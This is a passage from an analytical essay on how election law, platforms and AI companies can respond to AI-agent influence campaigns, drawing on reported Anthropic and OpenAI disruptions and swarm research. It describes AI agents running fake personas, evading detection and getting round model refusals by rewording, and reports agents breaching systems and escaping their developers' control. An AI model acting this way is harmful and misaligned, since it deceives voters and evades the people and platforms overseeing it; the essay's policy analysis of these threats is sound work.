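The court should compare the number of voters the posts reached with the number of votes needed to change the result. Suppose that 3,000 accounts reached 200,000 voters and the winner's margin was 100,000. Half of those voters would have had to turn out for the winner only because of the posts, which is implausible. If the margin were 2,000, only 1% would have had to do so, and the court would have a serious question to decide. Even then, it should ask who benefits from annulment.

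Complaints about labels, money and fake accounts should go to a regulator or court as soon as someone discovers the problem. Romania's electoral bureau had identified Georgescu's unlabelled posts four days before the first round, when enforcement could still have reduced their effect. After a vote, judges need to rule before the winner takes office if they can, while leaving time for a hearing. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the run-off. It could have asked whether the law allowed a short postponement while the parties responded to the intelligence notes.

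Legislators can settle some of this in advance. Since 2022 Norway's constitution has allowed parliament, by a two-thirds majority, to order a new election if an extraordinary event prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. That could cover thousands of false messages saying that polling stations had closed, but it would not cover a campaign like Georgescu's, which persuaded people to vote.

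## Applying these rules to AI agents

In the campaigns described so far, people decided what the accounts would do, even when software sent the posts. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, which can include opening accounts, writing posts and answering replies. Most of the laws discussed above require proof that a person meant to deceive voters or that a platform took too few precautions. People who use agents are less directly involved in what gets posted, which may make their intent harder to prove.

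Suppose the operator in country B replaces its employees with 3,000 agents and one user. The agents' model belongs to a company in country C, their software runs on a rented server in country D, and the voters are in the same EU member state as before. Six weeks before polling day, the user tells the agents to turn voters against the candidate and avoid suspension. The agents buy phone verifications, open the accounts, invent a life story for each one and start talking to voters. They drop arguments that nobody shares and open new accounts when the platform removes old ones. The user checks a dashboard once a week.

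### What operators have done with AI models

The nearest real case is a commercial influence service that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, detected in March 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the service used Claude to run 100 personas on Facebook and X, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. It ran at least four campaigns, apparently for different clients, on subjects including European energy security and Kenyan politics. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. The accounts were instructed to respond with humour and sarcasm when accused of being bots.

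Anthropic did not find out who was behind the service. It banned the accounts but could not confirm what the operators had deployed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger operation aimed at Malaysia. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operators loaded census data and millions of voter records into it and targeted all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. The software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it, and regularly changed its cookies and internet address. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts would be only four or five per constituency, too few to look like a local crowd in every constituency at once. But the platform could also inflate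 numbers directly, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account to support him.

The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it got one, but some people in the target state's government may not want such a campaign to stop.

In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts commented on them. The agency promoted whatever politics its customers paid for, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were.

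On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America under a fictional leader named Mia Clark and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this (CyberScoop, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

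Both companies rate a campaign's impact from 1 to 6. A campaign rated 2 has not spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

| Campaign | Who ran it | What the AI model did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian voters | Istanbul technology company | Helped build and run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Fake local news sites | French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles | 2 |
| Articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran | Operators apparently in Iran | Improved articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
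| Radio in the Central African Republic | Russian-speaking organiser in Bangui | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
| Politics in Latin America | Russian operators behind a research centre | Drafted fake leaks and internal reports | 5 |

The campaigns with the most fake accounts reached the fewest people. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI found false stories placed in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than fake social media accounts. The evidence is thin because the companies rated cases they had chosen to publish, and a campaign they stop early will score low. Still, an election official with little time should probably warn newsrooms about unfamiliar contributors and research institutes as well as look for bots.

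### From fake accounts to swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

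Some of the same researchers later divided AI-supported campaigns into four levels. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, describe them as follows:

- **AI-assisted content production:** people use a model to write, translate or vary their messages.
- **Coordinated synthetic personas:** many accounts keep distinct identities, but people still largely direct them.
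- **Adaptive multi-agent campaigning:** agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
- **Goal-revising swarms:** agents also change their intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves.

The Latin American campaign was AI-assisted content production, because people planned it and a model helped with the writing. The Malaysian accounts were coordinated synthetic personas. The 2025 service is harder to classify because Claude chose what the accounts did, but there is no public evidence that it changed tactics according to results. The agents in the invented case are adaptive, and they would become a goal-revising swarm if they switched on their own from targeting the candidate to discrediting the vote count.

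In their paper on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale anywhere. They are concerned that the components of such swarms are improving and becoming easier to obtain. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge and credible identities and models produce content in bulk. Models perform unevenly in African languages, which makes synthetic personas easier to spot but weakens the software that platforms use to detect them.

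*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model tools for operating on a simulated social network with moderation and users who pushed back. In one scenario, the model had to run a fake grassroots campaign to stop people voting. Anthropic used a version trained less to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Such a test covers a whole campaign, including obstacles, but real moderators may behave quite differently from simulated ones.

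In another simulation, Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues placed agents with a propaganda goal among agents playing ordinary users. The propagandists coordinated almost as closely when the researchers only told them who shared their goal as when they discussed and voted on a plan. An operator may therefore get a coordinated network without telling the agents to coordinate, so a prosecutor looking for such an instruction may not find one.

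### Whether agents could change votes

Researchers could not detect any effect of Russia's Internet Research Agency on American voters' opinions or turnout in 2016, and 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its posts, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note. They argue that relying on human staff limited how much the agency could post and how quickly it could learn from the results, and that AI agents could remove those limits.

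Conversations with AI models seem able to change political attitudes. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for a leading candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

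The participants had agreed to the conversation and knew they were talking to an AI, whereas an agent on X first has to get a stranger to answer. People who rate a candidate more or less warmly may also still vote the same way. Still, like the experiment with labelled policy messages, the finding is a reason to doubt that a label would protect a voter who is already absorbed in an argument.

### Who answers for what an agent posts

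California's bot law applies to a person who uses a bot, and an agent is not a person, so the obvious defendant in B is the user. The accounts fit the definition of a bot because no employee types anything. It is harder to determine whether the user intended to mislead people about the bot's identity and deceive them about the content, as the law requires.

The user never told the agents to pose as local residents or to say that a polling station had closed. If the agents did both because it worked, the user can say that the software chose to lie. A prosecutor could reply that nobody opens 3,000 accounts resembling 3,000 voters without meaning to mislead, and that the user kept the campaign running after seeing the accounts on the dashboard. This is a strong answer about the fake identities but a weaker one about the content of the posts. A user who never read the posts may not have known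 about a particular falsehood, so the law in effect rewards operators for not checking what their agents post.

The written instructions could make intent easier to prove than in older cases. The 2025 service's instruction to joke when accused of being a bot is close to direct evidence of an intent to hide what the accounts were. The model company may hold such material. OpenAI could read internal reports about wages, hiring and dismissals that its Russian customers had generated with ChatGPT, while investigators of Doppelgänger needed leaked files to learn such details. The target state would still need the company in C, or C's government, to cooperate in order to get the records.

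Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Barring the autonomy defense does not prove the intent that the bot law requires.

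California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the attack. Those were OpenAI's own agents, whereas the model company in C only sold a service to a customer who hid its purpose. But if a court decides what precautions a developer owes to outsiders, lawyers will try to apply the ruling to customers' agents too.

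Replacing employees with software can also rule out a conspiracy charge. American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency's staff with conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two people. A single user running 3,000 agents has not agreed with anyone, so prosecutors would need to find a client or supplier who knew of the plan, or charge the user with fraud or identity theft instead. Britain's foreign interference offence fits this case better because recklessness about the effect is enough, but prosecutors would still have to connect the user to a foreign power.

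Germany's labelling rule is the easiest to apply because it does not depend on intent. Under the EU's AI Act, the user does not qualify for the exemption for text that a person has reviewed, because nobody reads the posts before they go out. Both rules fit agents better than they fit the employees in the original version of the case.

### Silence rules and the platform's duties

The user gave the instruction six weeks before the vote, when campaigning was lawful, and did nothing during the election silence. The agents kept posting. A rule that bans spreading propaganda during the silence should still apply, just as it would to an advertisement booked a month earlier that appeared during the silence. The user could also have told the agents to stop at midnight.

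The argument is less clear for replies. If a voter asks an agent a question at 10:00 on polling day and it answers, the exchange looks more like private conversation than a rally. Legislators could settle this by making the person who starts an automated campaign responsible for ending it before the silence begins. That would have little effect on an operator abroad. But domestic parties may also use agents to answer voters, and an official can write to them a few weeks before the silence to ask for a switch-off time.

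The Digital Services Act needs less adjustment, because a platform's duties are the same whether a person or an agent picked the words. The difficulty is deciding which precautions are reasonable when detection becomes harder.

Investigators usually detect coordinated accounts by finding patterns too similar to have arisen independently, such as the timing of Matryoshka's replies. Agents can vary their wording, slang and posting times, so outsiders might see nothing unusual. The platform would still have phone numbers, login records and account creation dates, although operators try to hide those too, as the Malaysian software shows. Officials will therefore rely even more on platforms, and on rules such as the Commission's draft recommendation that platforms detect networks early.

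Removal orders under Article 9 would lose more of their effect. An authority has to list each illegal item, and by the time it sends the list, the agents may have abandoned the accounts that posted them and opened others. A platform that responds by removing accounts more aggressively will also remove those of real people who use AI to write. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that an openly disclosed AI tool can help someone take part in politics despite a language barrier or lack of time.

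### Whose regulator acts on the model company

The company in C is easier to find than the user in B and, unlike the platform, may have seen the instructions. If it offers its model in the EU, the AI Act applies to it wherever it is based. The European Commission supervises makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The election official therefore has to persuade a body that does not normally handle elections.

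The Act also requires makers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. Serious incidents include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A campaign of 3,000 dishonest accounts might count as a breach of those rules, but a company could reasonably doubt that, and it can't report a campaign it hasn't noticed.

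Countries outside the EU have less to rely on. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

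The breach had nothing to do with an election, but the same delay would matter a great deal during one. The shortest interval that fits those months, from 30 June to 1 September, is 63 days. Spain had less time than that between the announcement of its 2026 election and the vote, so a company that discovered a breach after the announcement and waited as long would have given its warning after polling day.

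Data breach laws do not fill the gap. They normally require an organisation to report the loss of data it holds, but in this case the company's agent was the intruder. A network of fake accounts involves no stolen data. A better rule would require a model company to notify the target state's election authority within a few days of confirming that its service had supported a covert campaign there, and to send the account names to the platforms at the same time. The election authority should be independent of the government, because a ruling party could use a list of suspected accounts to find its critics.

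### Account bans without a court

For now, the model company's main response is to ban the customer, which it can do without a judge, a treaty or the customer's real name. It can also act early, because it may see a campaign "while the operation is still being built", in Anthropic's words, reported by the radio station WDBO. Social media companies usually see only the finished accounts.

The ban was early only in a relative sense. The French agency's commenting accounts mostly dated from June and July 2025, and on 11 September its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anthropic's report covers campaigns it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after that day, when a six-week campaign would already have ended.

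Models can also refuse requests, with mixed results. Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, including one for a document it identified as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on. In the Central African Republic, it refused to name real people as militants in a text meant to prompt action by the security forces. The operator then attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

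Banned operators often return. OpenAI reported on a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024 and banned accounts linked to it again the following year, according to its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic's case in the Central African Republic and OpenAI's in Latin America both had apparent links to Politology, a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. If both companies are right, Politology was using at least two AI suppliers.

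National blocks are weak because users can bypass them with VPNs. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators there connected through VPNs. According to Fortune (2026), the banned users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel, did the same.

A customer can avoid the companies by downloading a model, and no company can then cut off their access. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers produced short political messages for invented personas. The experiments do not show what a whole campaign would cost, and small models may be poor at long conversations, but a campaign that mostly needs to look like a crowd could do without those.

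Bans are more useful when the company shares what it knows. Anthropic published samples of the fake French outlets, along with the domains and internet addresses behind the Malaysian platform. X can use such information to find accounts it has missed, and a hosting company can use it to recognise a customer. The operator can then lose accounts, domains and clients, while a ban alone interrupts its writing for a few days.

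Mistakes are harder to correct without a court. A human rights group that drafts leaflets under several names to protect its members could be mistaken for an influence operation. A European who loses a Facebook account can take the case to an independent dispute body under the Digital Services Act, but it is unclear whether a banned chatbot customer has an equivalent right. Companies also decide which campaigns to investigate and publicise, and outsiders cannot tell whether they pursue campaigns by a large client or a friendly government as diligently as Iranian ones.

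### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would make agents or their users easier to trace. One would give each agent an identifier, a credential that it shows to websites and that is linked to whoever is responsible for it. Platforms could then slow down or refuse agents without one, and officials could ask the issuer who was behind a harmful agent.

How much anonymity is lost depends on who can see the link between an agent and its user. If the public can see it, a dissident who uses an agent to publish under a false name is exposed. If only the issuer can see it, a court order or a hacker may still reveal it.

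An operator in an uncooperative state would leave the identifier out and have the agent use the website as a person would. The platform would then face the original problem of recognising the agent without one. Identifiers would mainly help platforms deal with businesses and parties that intend to obey the law, because platforms could treat their agents differently from unmarked ones.

### Proof that an account belongs to a human

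Proof of personhood instead has the account holder show that a real and distinct person is behind the account, for example with an identity document or a biometric scan. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues regard stronger proof of origin as one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric data creates privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

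Identity verification poses the greatest risk to people who oppose repressive governments. In Egypt, opponents of the regime used accounts without personal details and deleted posts that had called people to protest. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore propose that people should be able to verify themselves and still post under a pseudonym, with legal protection against unmasking. Cryptography can let a website confirm that a user is a real person without learning their name. A user who has to verify again every few months would still need to trust whoever issues the proof.

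Under such a system, the operator would need 3,000 willing people. If it could rent each person's proof for $10, the accounts would cost $30,000, about 125 times the $240 or so that phone verification would cost on Facebook. This might deter a small marketing firm but would hardly deter a state. A government that issues identity documents could also issue 3,000 of them to its own operators, and platforms could stop this only by refusing that country's documents, which would shut out its honest citizens too. The researchers whom the Russians recruited in Latin America were real people, so they would have passed any test of whether they were human.

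### Liability whatever the AI decided

Other countries could follow California in refusing to accept autonomy as a defence, and legislators could go further by making whoever launches an agent liable for its deception without proof of intent. Users could then no longer avoid liability by not reading what their agents post. If the rule applied only to users, it would have little direct effect on anonymity, because a court would need a user's name only after a complaint.

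Making model companies liable for their customers' campaigns could affect everyone's anonymity. A company that might have to pay for a campaign would want to know who its customers are, and would probably ask for identity documents before letting anyone run an agent. It might also refuse political work altogether, as Google and Meta refused political advertising, and that would hurt small parties more than rich ones. Meanwhile, a user outside the target state could download a model and run it without the company, leaving the target state's court with nobody to collect from.

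A narrower rule would make the company liable only if it ignored clear warnings, such as a report from a platform naming the customer's accounts. The company could comply without checking every user's identity, and the official would have a reason to send the report in writing.

### An international observatory

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. An impartial body could evaluate the claims in severe cross-border cases. The observatory could not punish anyone, but regulators could use its reports to support their own fines or sanctions. In November 2026, such an observatory could have helped Spain, which depended on outside groups for the public findings on Matryoshka.

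The loss of anonymity would be fairly small if the observatory collected data on groups of accounts rather than individuals, and under the proposal its inputs would be narrowly defined to protect privacy. It could still mistakenly name a real person as part of a network. An operator in an uncooperative state can't hide from the observatory, because its accounts have to be visible to voters. But the operator can ignore the reports or flood the observatory with false ones about its opponents. Some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign can make voters doubt genuine posts too.

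Who runs the observatory would matter. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that the African Union and regional organisations such as ECOWAS, the West African bloc, extend their election observation to joint monitoring of AI-enabled campaigns. But some member governments run online influence campaigns themselves. Ethiopia's government has organised a "media army" and paid influencers to dominate online debate, according to research the paper cites, and Uganda blocked Facebook after the company removed accounts linked to the state. If such governments could veto the monitoring body's reports, it would have trouble publishing the most important ones.
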